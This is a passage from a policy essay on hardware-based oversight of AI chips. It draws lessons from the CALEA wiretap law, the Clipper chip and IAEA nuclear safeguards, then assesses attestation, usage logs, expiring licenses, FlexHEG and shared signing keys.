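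CALEA did not apply in Greece, but American wiretap systems were later breached too. In 2024, US officials disclosed that a suspected Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American carriers. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the group breached at least nine, including Verizon and AT&T. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said the intruders had stolen call records and some private communications, and had copied information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn whom the United States was watching.

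Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence against built-in access than the Greek affair. The two agencies did not say that the intruders got in through the wiretap systems, and the carriers had other weaknesses. Gallagher reports that a study commissioned by CISA warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US networks, and that the agency kept the study from the public for four years. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Stranger Pings* (August 2026) found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had a large presence in the United States after regulators had denied or revoked their licenses. DiMolfetta's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026) reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers. The intruders had so many possible ways in that they might have stolen calls and records even if CALEA had never existed,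 but the wiretap systems gave them more to steal.

In January 2025, the FCC interpreted CALEA as requiring carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, but it withdrew that interpretation in November 2025.

### Why the Clipper chip failed

CALEA gave police access to calls, but they could not understand calls that customers had encrypted. In April 1993, the Clinton administration had proposed solving this problem with the Clipper chip. The chip would encrypt telephone conversations, and two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key in escrow. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls.

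Use of the chip was voluntary outside the government, which hoped its own purchases would create a market. AT&T built the chip into a telephone security device, but few private customers wanted it. In 1994, Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher, showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the escrow. The administration had largely given up on the chip by 1996.

CALEA differed most clearly in that carriers were legally required to comply, and courts could fine a company up to $10,000 a day for violating an enforcement order. But the FBI never sought such an order, because the law treated old equipment as compliant and the FCC had granted extensions for much of the rest. The requirement still gave manufacturers a reason to develop the software, and a handful of them supplied switches to carriers across the country. The FBI could therefore buy licenses in bulk, without persuading millions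 of telephone users to choose a product.

Those users also had no easy way to avoid CALEA, since any large carrier had the same obligation. People who wanted encryption could ignore Clipper and use other products, such as PGP, which had been available for free since 1991. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a chip whose keys the US government held. A wiretap feature in a telephone switch was easier to sell abroad because the local carrier operated it and foreign governments could use it for their own investigations.

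All of these differences favored CALEA, so comparing two cases cannot show which mattered most. Congress also avoided the hardest part of Clipper's task by leaving customers' own encryption out of CALEA. That exemption later had a security benefit. After the Salt Typhoon disclosures, CISA advised people at high risk of surveillance to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which carriers cannot read.

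### What CALEA fixed, and for how long

CALEA required switches to deliver certain information in an agreed form, but manufacturers could redesign them as long as they still did so. Because the duty was tied to this function rather than to particular equipment, it outlasted the switches of 1994 and could also apply to the internet. The exemption for old equipment was designed to be temporary and ended whenever a carrier replaced or substantially upgraded a switch.

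Adding wiretap access to an existing switch was often cheap, but it required many parties to agree. Manufacturers had to write the software, carriers had to activate it, and the FBI and industry had to settle on a standard, with the FCC and the courts resolving disputes. Removing the access would require Congress to repeal or amend CALEA, over the likely objections of the police. That makes the access a stronger candidate for lock-in than the gaps in old switches, although it could persist simply because lawmakers still want it.

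The law enabled targeted surveillance under court order but left police unable to read communications that customers had encrypted themselves. It did not give the government a way to measure compliance.

### What carries over to AI chips

The concentration of AI chip design among a few companies favors a mandate. A rule for those companies would reach most new chips, much as the FBI's agreements with a few telephone switch manufacturers reached most carriers. The experience with CALEA also suggests that regulators need separate rules for including a feature and activating it. If chipmakers include an oversight feature but owners must pay to turn it on, many owners may wait for someone else to pay, as the carriers did.

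The Greek affair is also relevant to current claims that chip tracking creates backdoors, because a dormant feature in a chip sold worldwide could expose owners who never asked for it. CALEA requires a carrier employee to take part in activating a wiretap, which suggests one safeguard. If a data center's owner had to approve each use of an oversight feature, the chip's maker or an exporting government could not use it secretly. But the owner could also refuse, so inspectors would need some legal power over the owner.

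A major difference is that AI infrastructure is growing faster. CALEA's first technical standard took about three years, and if the stock of AI chips doubled every nine months, it would grow 16-fold in that time. Once a standard was in place, the same growth would reduce chips without the feature to a small share of the total faster than carriers replaced their switches. A long dispute over standards would therefore do more harm than it did with telephones, but an exemption for older equipment might lose importance sooner.

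An exemption would also be riskier for chips because the owner of an old AI chip can sell it to someone in another country, where it can keep working without the feature. A telephone switch served a particular network, and a carrier that replaced it had to comply with the new rules. A rule modeled on CALEA would miss resold chips unless its exemption ended on resale, and enforcing that condition would require a record of who owned the chips.

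Congress also knew what it wanted CALEA to preserve. Police had tapped telephones for decades, so everyone understood what a wiretap should deliver, yet the parties still spent years arguing over a small part of the standard. Governments have no comparable experience of supervising AI through chips. They would first have to decide whether to monitor a chip's location, the amount of computation it had done or the kind of model it was training, and each choice could require a different feature. Foreign governments whose cooperation Washington needed might also want different information, or refuse to let Washington collect what it wanted.

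## Nuclear safeguards designed into plants or added afterwards

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections and measurements used to check whether a country is diverting nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies them in countries that have promised, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to build nuclear weapons. Safeguards are closer than CALEA to what an AI agreement between rival countries would need, because the inspectors work for an international body.

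Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium, which can be used in new fuel or potentially in a bomb. The IAEA had to add much of its safeguards equipment to Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant after construction, but it started planning safeguards for a later Japanese plant, Rokkasho, years before construction began.

### The limits of measuring plutonium

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, and aims to detect the sudden loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. Its basic method is bookkeeping. The operator takes the opening stock, adds what came in, subtracts what went out and compares the result with what is physically in the plant. Inspectors check some of the measurements independently. A shortfall could come from theft, measurement error or plutonium stuck inside the equipment.

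At a large plant, a small percentage error in measurement amounts to a lot of plutonium. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) quotes an example from Shirley Johnson, who led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho. The plant can process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1% of which is plutonium, or 8,000 kg. A 1% uncertainty in that amount is 80 kg, ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kg.

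The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives a formula that the IAEA used to calculate it:

$$E = 3.29\,\sigma A$$

Here $A$ is the plutonium handled between two inventories and $\sigma$ is the relative uncertainty. If inspectors raise an alarm when the shortfall exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, false alarms occur 5% of the time. A real loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations to be detected 95% of the time, which gives the factor of 3.29. For 8,000 kg and 1%, $E$ is about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg, the alarm would sound about 6% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate.

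More frequent inventories would help, because less plutonium passes through between them. For one week's throughput, the formula gives about 5 kg. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, partly because the operator has to clean out the equipment. Near-real-time accountancy instead estimates what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running. Those estimates also have errors, and Kuperman and colleagues cite an uncertainty of 6% for one such system at Rokkasho.

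### Why inspectors also needed seals and cameras

Since bookkeeping could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium, the IAEA also needed ways to detect anyone moving it. Inspectors put seals on tanks that show if someone has opened them. At Rokkasho, 12 cameras monitor the spent-fuel ponds from above, and six more underwater show whether shipping casks leave empty. Radiation detectors in the canals show whether fuel is going in or out. Handling more plutonium increases a plant's accounting error, but it does not automatically make seals or cameras less reliable.

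The plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras and seals to cover them all. Inspectors therefore also arrive at short notice, take random samples and check operating records to see whether the plant is running as its operator declared. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, considered well-trained inspectors more valuable than any of the electronic systems.

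An accident at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, shows how slowly material accounting can detect a loss. A pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, more than 20 significant quantities, and nobody noticed a discrepancy for eight months. Euratom, the European body responsible for inspecting the plant, missed it too. The company's safeguards staff found the first sign of trouble, while several safety detectors were malfunctioning.

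### Tokai: adding equipment to a finished plant

Tokai started operating in 1977 and could process about 100 tonnes of fuel a year. At the time, a country did not have to send the IAEA a plant's design information until six months before the plant opened, when the building was already complete. According to Ehinger and Johnson, safeguards had not been a priority in Tokai's construction or operation, and the first retrofits were unusable or inadequate. In 1987, the IAEA began an improvement plan that listed 28 needs and lasted about ten years.

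Some additions worked well. New pressure instruments measured the liquid in tanks more accurately, and continuous monitoring gave inspectors valuable evidence. Other improvements took much longer or never happened. Engineers began studying near-real-time accountancy at Tokai in 1978, but the plant did not use it until 1991. The IAEA also wanted a sampling system that could run without an inspector present, but concluded that installing an acceptable one would be too intrusive and expensive. Ehinger and Johnson describe running new data lines through a finished plant as "nearly impossible".

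Late planning was one cause, and the technology of the time was another. The measuring instruments available when Tokai was built could not send data to a computer, so Tokai's designers could not have installed the later systems even if inspectors had asked for them, though the designers could have left room for more cables.

In January 2003, Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than the incoming fuel should have contained. It later attributed all but 59 kg to waste, fuel cladding and radioactive decay. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could have known those amounts so precisely.

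A late correction was expensive at a separate plutonium fuel plant on the same site. Plutonium powder stuck inside its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle the material, and by 1994, 69 kg was unaccounted for. Instruments could measure the stuck powder only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that enough for a bomb was missing, even if the measurements showed all 69 kg. It asked the operator to cut the boxes open. The operator resisted until a Washington advocacy group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million cleaning out the old boxes and installing new ones. By November 1996, the discrepancy was below 10 kg. The $100 million also paid for recovering the plutonium, so it overstates the cost of better measurement alone.

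The reprocessing plant's owner decided in 2014 to close it because meeting the safety rules introduced after the Fukushima accident would have cost more than 100 billion yen, according to The Japan Times (2014). Safeguards were not a factor in the decision.

### Rokkasho: planning before construction

The IAEA began planning for Rokkasho in 1987, six years before construction started. From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 experts from five countries, the IAEA and the European Commission discussed how to inspect such a large plant. The result was more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Before builders closed off the areas that would become radioactive, inspectors helped calibrate nearly 100 tanks. A laser scanner recorded the layout so inspectors could check for later changes.

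Early planning did not prevent expensive late changes. When the first design information arrived, the IAEA did not yet know what it needed, and the operator's contracts made the design hard to alter. The Japanese built and tested an exact copy of the tank that measures incoming fuel, but during commissioning engineers discovered that sheaths around the real tank's measuring tubes trapped air and distorted the readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost.

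Most of the monitoring systems also lacked good ways to prove that nobody had altered their data, and adding these later raised the cost significantly. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010), the two engineers' shorter account, calls designing data systems after a plant is almost complete "a costly and frustrating experience".

Early on, the experts had recommended that inspectors share instruments with the operator to save money and space. But sharing added costs because each party needed assurance that the others could not tamper with the results, and Ehinger and Johnson concluded that equipment owned by the IAEA might have been cheaper.

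Inspectors get far more information at Rokkasho than they did at Tokai, but Rokkasho's size makes the accounting problem worse. The table shows the formula's results for both plants at full capacity, assuming one inventory a year, fuel that is 1% plutonium and a measurement uncertainty of 1%.

| | Tokai | Rokkasho |
|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel per year | 100 tonnes | 800 tonnes |
| Plutonium per year | 1,000 kg | 8,000 kg |
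| Amount in doubt | 10 kg | 80 kg |
| Loss detectable 95% of the time | 33 kg | 263 kg |

Even if better instruments reduced the uncertainty to 0.7%, the threshold at Rokkasho would still be about 184 kg. Johnson acknowledged in 2006 that accounting could not meet the 8 kg goal there at that level of accuracy.

The engineers who designed Rokkasho's safeguards credited the system's success to full cooperation from Japan and the operator, and Lyman expects the same system to fail in a hostile country. He also criticized the IAEA for sharing its on-site laboratory with the operator. Ehinger and Johnson, however, describe the lab as shared with the Japanese state, and Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority reports that the IAEA and Japan have run it jointly since 2005. Sharing the lab with the state is still a weakness if the state is under suspicion.

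### How inspectors got into centrifuge plants

Centrifuge plants enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in machines connected in large groups called cascades. Rearranging the connections could turn a plant that makes reactor fuel into one that makes weapons material, so inspectors wanted to see inside the cascade halls. The plants' owners feared that inspectors would learn how the centrifuges worked. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disagreements, especially over this access, delayed a standard safeguards approach for more than a decade.

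In November 1980, six governments with centrifuge technology joined the IAEA and Euratom in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, as Menzel recounts in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. In February 1983 they reached a compromise under which inspectors would work outside the cascade halls and make a limited number of unannounced visits inside. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the same approach was to apply to every country with the technology. Equal treatment mattered commercially because no company had to expose more than its competitors.

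The compromise depended on the layout of the plants. Uranium enters and leaves a cascade through pipes that run to other parts of the building, where inspectors can weigh and sample it without seeing a centrifuge. They need to enter the cascade halls only to check that nobody has changed the cascades or is secretly making highly enriched uranium. An owner can screen off the machines to make those visits less revealing, but the screens can also hide what the inspectors came to see. In 2004, inspectors at Brazil's Resende plant found large parts of it behind walls and coverings. Brazil and the IAEA agreed on access later that year.

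Joint ownership complicated the negotiations. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran their enrichment program together and struggled to agree on a common position. By late 1981, the British and Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with inspectors for the plant at Almelo. Walker still thinks the partnership did more good than harm, because shared control of enrichment is a barrier to making weapons.

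### Does early planning save money?

The IAEA now encourages "safeguards by design", which means considering inspection from the start of a plant's design. Its guidance, *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* (2019), is voluntary. But most countries must submit preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build, much earlier than was required for Tokai.

Much of the advice concerns simple features such as wall openings for cables, reliable power, data lines and lockable space for equipment. Builders can provide these before anyone decides where a camera will go. The advice also includes leaving room for replacement equipment of a different size.

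The IAEA's *Safeguards by Design* lists a lower risk of costly retrofits among the benefits of the approach. The experience at both plants supports this, but it does not show how much early planning saves, because Ehinger and Johnson do not give both an early and a late installation price for the same feature. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025) puts that plant's construction cost at 3.7 trillion yen, about $25 billion, but the savings cannot be worked out from this figure because it covers the whole plant and reflects years of delay and new regulatory standards.

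The case for designing safeguards in early is strongest for cables, power and space, which cost little during construction and are useful for many kinds of equipment. It is weaker for choosing particular instruments. Rokkasho's planners chose instruments early for some systems and then paid to modify those systems.

### What was hard to change, and who had to agree

The tanks, pipes and cables in a reprocessing plant are fixed in place inside rooms that become too radioactive to enter. Tokai's layout constrained inspectors for 37 years, and Rokkasho is budgeted for 40 years of operation. Changing a working plant usually requires the consent of the operator, the national government and the IAEA. One party can delay the others, as the operator of Tokai's fuel plant and the Brazilian government both did.

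These choices also determined which checks were possible. Tokai lacked spare cable routes, which made remote monitoring harder and left more work for inspectors on site. The Hexapartite compromise allowed surprise checks of the cascades but ruled out continuous monitoring.

Tokai's missing sampling system is a plausible example of lock-in, because the IAEA wanted it and the cost of altering a working plant was an obstacle. However, engineers may not have been able to build a suitable system in the 1970s. The 80 kg of uncertainty at Rokkasho is not lock-in, because no available design would have removed it.

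### How far the comparison applies to AI

Data centers should be much easier to retrofit than reprocessing plants, because technicians can enter the halls every day and owners replace the servers every few years. The IAEA's advice applies best to the building, where spare cable routes, power and secure rooms could serve several generations of hardware.

The slow, plant-by-plant work at Rokkasho would not suit AI. The IAEA's project office there developed over 15 years, from 1991 to 2006, whereas a data center can take less than three years from conception to completion. Kuperman and colleagues counted only about 25 operating nuclear fuel-cycle plants worldwide, far fewer than the number of large data centers. Inspectors of AI would need a standard design that builders could copy across many sites.

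A company operates Rokkasho too, so private ownership is not the main obstacle. The difference is that Japan had accepted inspections by treaty, and its government shared the costs with the company and the IAEA. AI companies have no comparable duty to admit international inspectors, and no equivalent of the IAEA exists to send them. Proposed AI treaties would have to create both. Until then, nobody can tell a data center's designer which measurements inspectors will accept. Even the IAEA, with 30 years of experience, could not specify its needs early enough at Rokkasho.

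The Hexapartite compromise is a useful model for protecting AI companies' secrets, but surprise visits would reveal less in a data center than in an enrichment plant. Rearranging a centrifuge cascade takes physical work, while operators can switch a cluster from a forbidden program to a permitted one before an inspector gets inside. Inspectors would therefore need trustworthy records of what the chips had been doing. As with plutonium, the same percentage error in measuring computation would leave a larger amount unaccounted for as clusters grew.

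Seals and cameras, which made up for some of the weakness in plutonium accounting, would help inspectors keep track of chips but would not stop a company from sending a finished model out of the building over a network.

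## Security features built into AI chips

Records of a chip's activity are useful to an inspector only if the data center's operator can't falsify them. AI chips already contain some of the components needed to produce such records, because companies that rent computing power want protection from the machines' owners. Proposals to log or license chip use would build on these components, but the most secure versions require a redesigned chip.

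### From a factory key to a sealed workload

Nvidia fuses cryptographic keys into each H100 during manufacture, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A private key stays inside the chip and signs messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. As long as the private key never leaves the chip, a valid signature shows that a message came from that chip.

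When the chip powers on, a feature called secure boot checks that the firmware carries the maker's signature before running it. Firmware without a valid signature does not load, so an owner can't simply install a version that reports false information.

Attestation lets someone outside the building check which firmware a chip is running. The outsider sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip replies with that number and a description of its firmware, both signed with the chip's own key. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an earlier reply would fail the check. The outsider then compares the description with the versions the maker has approved.

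Confidential computing uses attestation to protect a customer's work from the machine's operator. For example, an AI developer can send a valuable model to rented servers in encrypted form. According to NVIDIA, a separate key service releases the decryption key into protected memory only after the hardware passes attestation. The model then runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the operator's software cannot read. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* puts the speed at up to 98% of an unprotected system's.

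### Which chips have these features

Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips support attestation and confidential computing, so anyone who bought an H100 or a later Nvidia data-center chip already has the basic components. A rule that relied on these features would need suitable software and server settings, but not a new generation of chips.

The protection has grown from a single GPU to a whole rack. The H100 could encrypt traffic between one GPU and its CPU, but large models need many GPUs working together. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, expected that protecting such a job would also require encryption hardware on NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia has since added it. On the Vera Rubin NVL72, the protection covers a rack of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. VentureBeat describes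 it as the first platform to do this for a whole rack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) is therefore out of date in treating the restriction to one GPU as the main limitation.

A training run on 100,000 of these GPUs would use about 1,400 racks. Even if every rack in a report attested correctly, the operator could have left others out, so a verifier would also need to know which racks belonged to the cluster.

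A broad rule would also depend on other chipmakers. AMD's server CPUs can isolate a whole virtual machine and attest to it, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this less relevant to advanced AI because the attestation comes mainly from the CPU. AMD also advertises verified firmware and encrypted communication between GPUs for its MI350 series of AI chips. In November 2025, Google announced a service that handles some phone users' requests on its TPUs inside an attested environment. Google runs most TPUs in its own data centers, so customers have to trust one company as both maker and operator. Researchers at Huawei published a design for confidential computing on the company's Ascend chips in 2024, but that doesn't show that the chips on sale have it. None of this shows rack-wide protection comparable to Rubin's.

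Sealing a workload can both help and hinder oversight. A developer could prove that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But a cloud company that the government had asked to watch its customers could no longer look at their data or code, though it would still know how many chips each customer rented, for how long, and how much power the chips drew. The developer also chooses what to prove, unless a law or contract requires particular evidence.

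### Logs of what a chip has done

Attestation describes a chip at one moment, but a regulator that wants to know how much computation went into a model needs a record over time. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a chip could keep one. A meter inside the protected area counts a quantity such as clock cycles, the chip signs the totals, and a verifier uses the chip's public key to check them.

The H100 already counts its operations, its memory use and the data it exchanges with other chips, so a firmware update might be enough for a simple log. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as the cheapest approach and the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. A stronger log would normally require a new die, because it needs a dedicated counter and memory that keeps its contents without power and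 that the owner cannot reset.

A log could also cover what the chips were training. Yonadav Shavit has proposed firmware that periodically takes a snapshot of a model's weights and stores a hash of it, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. The developer would later give a record of the training to inspectors, who would rerun parts of it on a cluster that both sides trusted and check that the results matched the stored hashes. Shavit left the design of a secure and efficient procedure to future work.

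### Licenses that expire

A log leaves enforcement to whoever reads it, whereas an operating license would stop a chip from working without permission. This license is a digital file that the chip checks, separate from the legal permit an exporter gets from a government.

In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip stores the license provider's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. The provider signs a file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a fixed amount of work. The chip checks the signature, rejects files that are for another chip or already used, and deducts its work from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows sharply. A proposal from the research organization RAND would slow it to 1% of its normal performance.

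If each license covered 30 days of continuous use, a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would need an allowance of about 5.2 × 10^15 cycles. Renewing 10 million chips every 30 days would take about four signatures a second, which is easy for a computer, but deciding which owners qualify is much harder. A chip could keep running for up to 30 days after the provider decided not to renew its license. With shorter licenses, that decision would take effect sooner, but an outage at the provider would also interrupt legitimate work sooner.

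The hardware required depends on the expected attacker. Intel already sells processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a license, and firmware might provide a similar basic lock on chips with suitable secure memory. To stop a determined owner, James Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of small lock circuits across the die, each controlling logic that the chip needs to work. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of these circuits would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* questions whether the circuits could stay that small once they included defenses against physical attack, but even circuits three times the size would use only 1.5% of the transistors. The circuits would also require a new die, which takes more than two years and looks like a bigger obstacle than the space.

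Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed computer chips, wants a law requiring licenses to run AI chips. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to stop chips from booting if they lacked the proper license under export controls. The Chip Security Act, which he cosponsored that year, was milder. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft did not mandate kill switches, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and postponed any decision on slowing chips down until after a feasibility study. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that Foster said in November 2026 he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year, which would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that license before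 the chip could connect.

That description leaves most of the engineering unspecified. If the check runs on a network or on the maker's servers, firmware and other software might be enough, but an owner might avoid the check by keeping the chips on a private network. If the chip itself must be unable to compute without a license, even when its owner tries to defeat the restriction, Congress would be asking for a new die, and chips already sold would not get the strongest protection.

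### FlexHEG: a second processor that checks the rules

A license circuit in the die can enforce only the kinds of limits its designers anticipated. FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would let governments change the rules after the chips are sold. It pairs an AI chip with a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant enclosure.

The guarantee processor monitors the instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip, encrypts the data and checks the activity against the current rules. If a rule capped the computation in a training run, the processors would add up the work without counting any of it twice and sign a statement of the total. They could also support negative claims, such as that a cluster did no training in a given month, by accounting for all the work its chips did. If sensors detected someone breaking into the enclosure, the device would erase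 its keys and could blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

An early version would need a new board and an enclosure but could in principle leave the AI chip's die unchanged. A die that works only with its own guarantee processor would be harder to remove from the system and use elsewhere, but would require a full redesign. Nobody has published measurements of how much the second processor would slow the AI chip by handling all its traffic.

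Maintenance is another difficulty. The enclosure has to let out the heat from a chip that draws hundreds of watts, and technicians have to be able to replace failed parts. At the H100 replacement rate mentioned earlier, 0.82% a year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about two replacements a day. If each chip also had one false alarm per century, and every alarm permanently disabled the chip, the cluster would lose another 1,000 chips a year, or nearly three a day.

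### How close the proposals are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-level scale. The levels include "near-term" (needs engineering but no fundamental research), "requires R&D" (plausible but has no working prototype), and "speculative" (only a concept). The table lists each mechanism's rating and the hardware changes it would probably need.

| Mechanism | Change needed | Rating |
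|---|---|---|
| Attestation using commercial features | Firmware and other software | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists a state with physical access | New die, probably with an enclosure | Requires R&D |
| Tamper-resistant log of computation | Firmware for a weak version, new die for a strong one | Requires R&D |
| Expiring operating license | Firmware for a weak version, new die for a strong one | Requires R&D |
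| FlexHEG | New board and enclosure, possibly a new die | Requires R&D |
| Training that starts only if several parties sign | Software and shared control of keys, on top of a secure chip | Speculative |

O'Gara and colleagues, whose report came out of a workshop in August 2024, give no ratings but reach similar conclusions. They consider methods that work with existing chips more promising than major changes to the die, because such changes could take several years to reach production while the number of chips without them grows. But they say researchers have not yet established how well today's protected areas and counters would withstand attacks by the chip's owner. Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and small controllers, which produce far less heat than an AI chip.

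FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version of it is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that metering built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have it. The four-year estimate may be too pessimistic during a boom, because if total computing power doubled every nine months, older chips made without the feature would fall to 2.5% of the total in that time. The development period is the greater concern, because every chip sold during it would lack the feature.

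### Will customers pay for it?

Onni Aarne (2025), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in the conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that operators should treat verifiability as part of data center security. By Aarne's definition, a data center is verifiable if an operator or user can prove to outsiders how it is set up and what it is running. Attestation and confidential computing already make this possible for some devices. Aarne would extend them to the whole building and add access controls and security cameras that outsiders could check for tampering. Aarne thinks commercial benefits would help motivate companies to make their data centers verifiable.

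Such a data center would be easier for customers to trust. AI developers could continuously show regulators that they were meeting security requirements, and could place valuable models abroad with less risk. Governments might later use the same equipment to check that a company was running a model with agreed safeguards. Aarne acknowledged that this would take research and precise standards before any government could mandate it or make an agreement about it.

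Developments since the talk support the commercial part of the argument. In October 2026, Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, intended for leading AI developers that run models on dedicated servers owned by other companies, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists 11 cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. O'Gara and colleagues had suggested that a regulator could limit a cluster's size by controlling the keys to its encrypted links. Nvidia then built encrypted links into Rubin to sell as a security feature.

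But a customer and a treaty inspector want protection from different people. A developer that rents servers wants to keep the servers' owner out, while an inspector has to assume that the developer and the owner may be working together. With Confidential Bare Metal, the developer operates and verifies the protected environment itself. A developer that owns its data center would still want protection against thieves and disloyal staff, but it has little commercial reason to buy hardware that stops it from falsifying its own records. A government running a secret program on its own chips has even less reason to buy such hardware.

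Commercial chips reflect these priorities. RAND's analysis, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in the trusted execution environments of widely used processors, and the makers of many commercial systems do not claim that their products can withstand a skilled attacker with physical access.

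Even against a state, imperfect protection could be useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that altering thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive, and that the aim should be to make tampering leave evidence, as nuclear seals do. If a government has altered a fraction $f$ of its chips and inspectors can recognize an altered chip, examining $n$ chips at random will expose the tampering with probability

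$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

Suppose the government has altered 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a cluster. A random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. If the government has altered only ten, the chance falls to 3%, so sampling would not protect a rule that someone could defeat by altering a few chips. Sampling would also fail to detect a hidden weakness inserted during design or manufacture, because every chip would look the same. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers such a weakness the more serious threat from states.

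O'Gara and colleagues hope that frequent upgrades will limit the damage from any one flaw, since a maker can fix it in the next generation. They assume AI chips last about three years, but some have stayed in service for eight or nine. A flaw that firmware cannot fix could therefore remain exploitable in old chips long after the maker has corrected the design.

### Who holds the signing keys

Control over which firmware and licenses count as valid may last longer than any particular feature. Nvidia has this control over its current chips because secure boot accepts only firmware with an approved signature. Through updates, Nvidia could add a usage log, change what it recorded or remove it, and owners could not write their own replacement. A government with legal authority over Nvidia might order any of these changes. Owners could decline an update, but attestation would show that they were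 using the old version, and an expiring license could force them to accept the new one.

Licensing adds a further key, which may be harder to change. Petrie's design puts the license provider's public key permanently into the circuitry. Suppose the US government is the only provider when a chip is made and later agrees to transfer control to an international body. The chip could not verify the new body's signature. American officials would have to sign licenses on its behalf for as long as the chip remained in use, or hand over the private key, in which case the new body would have to trust that nobody had kept a copy. If the provider lost the private key, every chip that depended on it would stop when its last license ran out.

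Designers could avoid some of this by letting the original key authorize a successor. That would make the system easier to change but leave the decision with whoever held the first key. A successor key would not help if the signature method itself became insecure, and a method that exists only in silicon can't be changed without replacing the chip.

Petrie and colleagues have proposed that some decisions should need approval from all, or a majority, of a defined group of governments. If $n$ governments hold keys and $k$ must sign, any $k$ of them can approve a decision and any $n - k + 1$ can block it. With five governments and three required signatures, any three can approve a decision or block it. If all five must sign, any one government can block it.

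The effect of a veto depends on what the chips do when governments reach no decision. If the chips need unanimous approval to keep running, one government can shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature. If disabling a chip requires unanimity, each government can protect its own chips from punishment. If changing the rules requires unanimity, any government can keep the original rules in force. Majority voting would reduce these problems, but a country might then have to accept that its rivals could outvote it and turn off its data centers, a kind of power the IAEA does not have over nuclear plants.

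No prototype exists for shared control of training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several open questions, including who would choose the signatories and what would happen if one failed to respond. FlexHEG's designers recommend making the guarantee processor's design open source so that outsiders can examine how it checks the rules. Foreign buyers would still need evidence that the factory had followed the published design and kept no copies of the private keys.

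Sharing control of a chip between governments can be technically much harder after the chip's design is final. Before then, engineers can add another government's public key with a few hundred bits of permanent memory and some extra logic to check its signature. If the finished chip has no way to accept new keys, adding that government later means making new chips.

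## Location checks on exported chips

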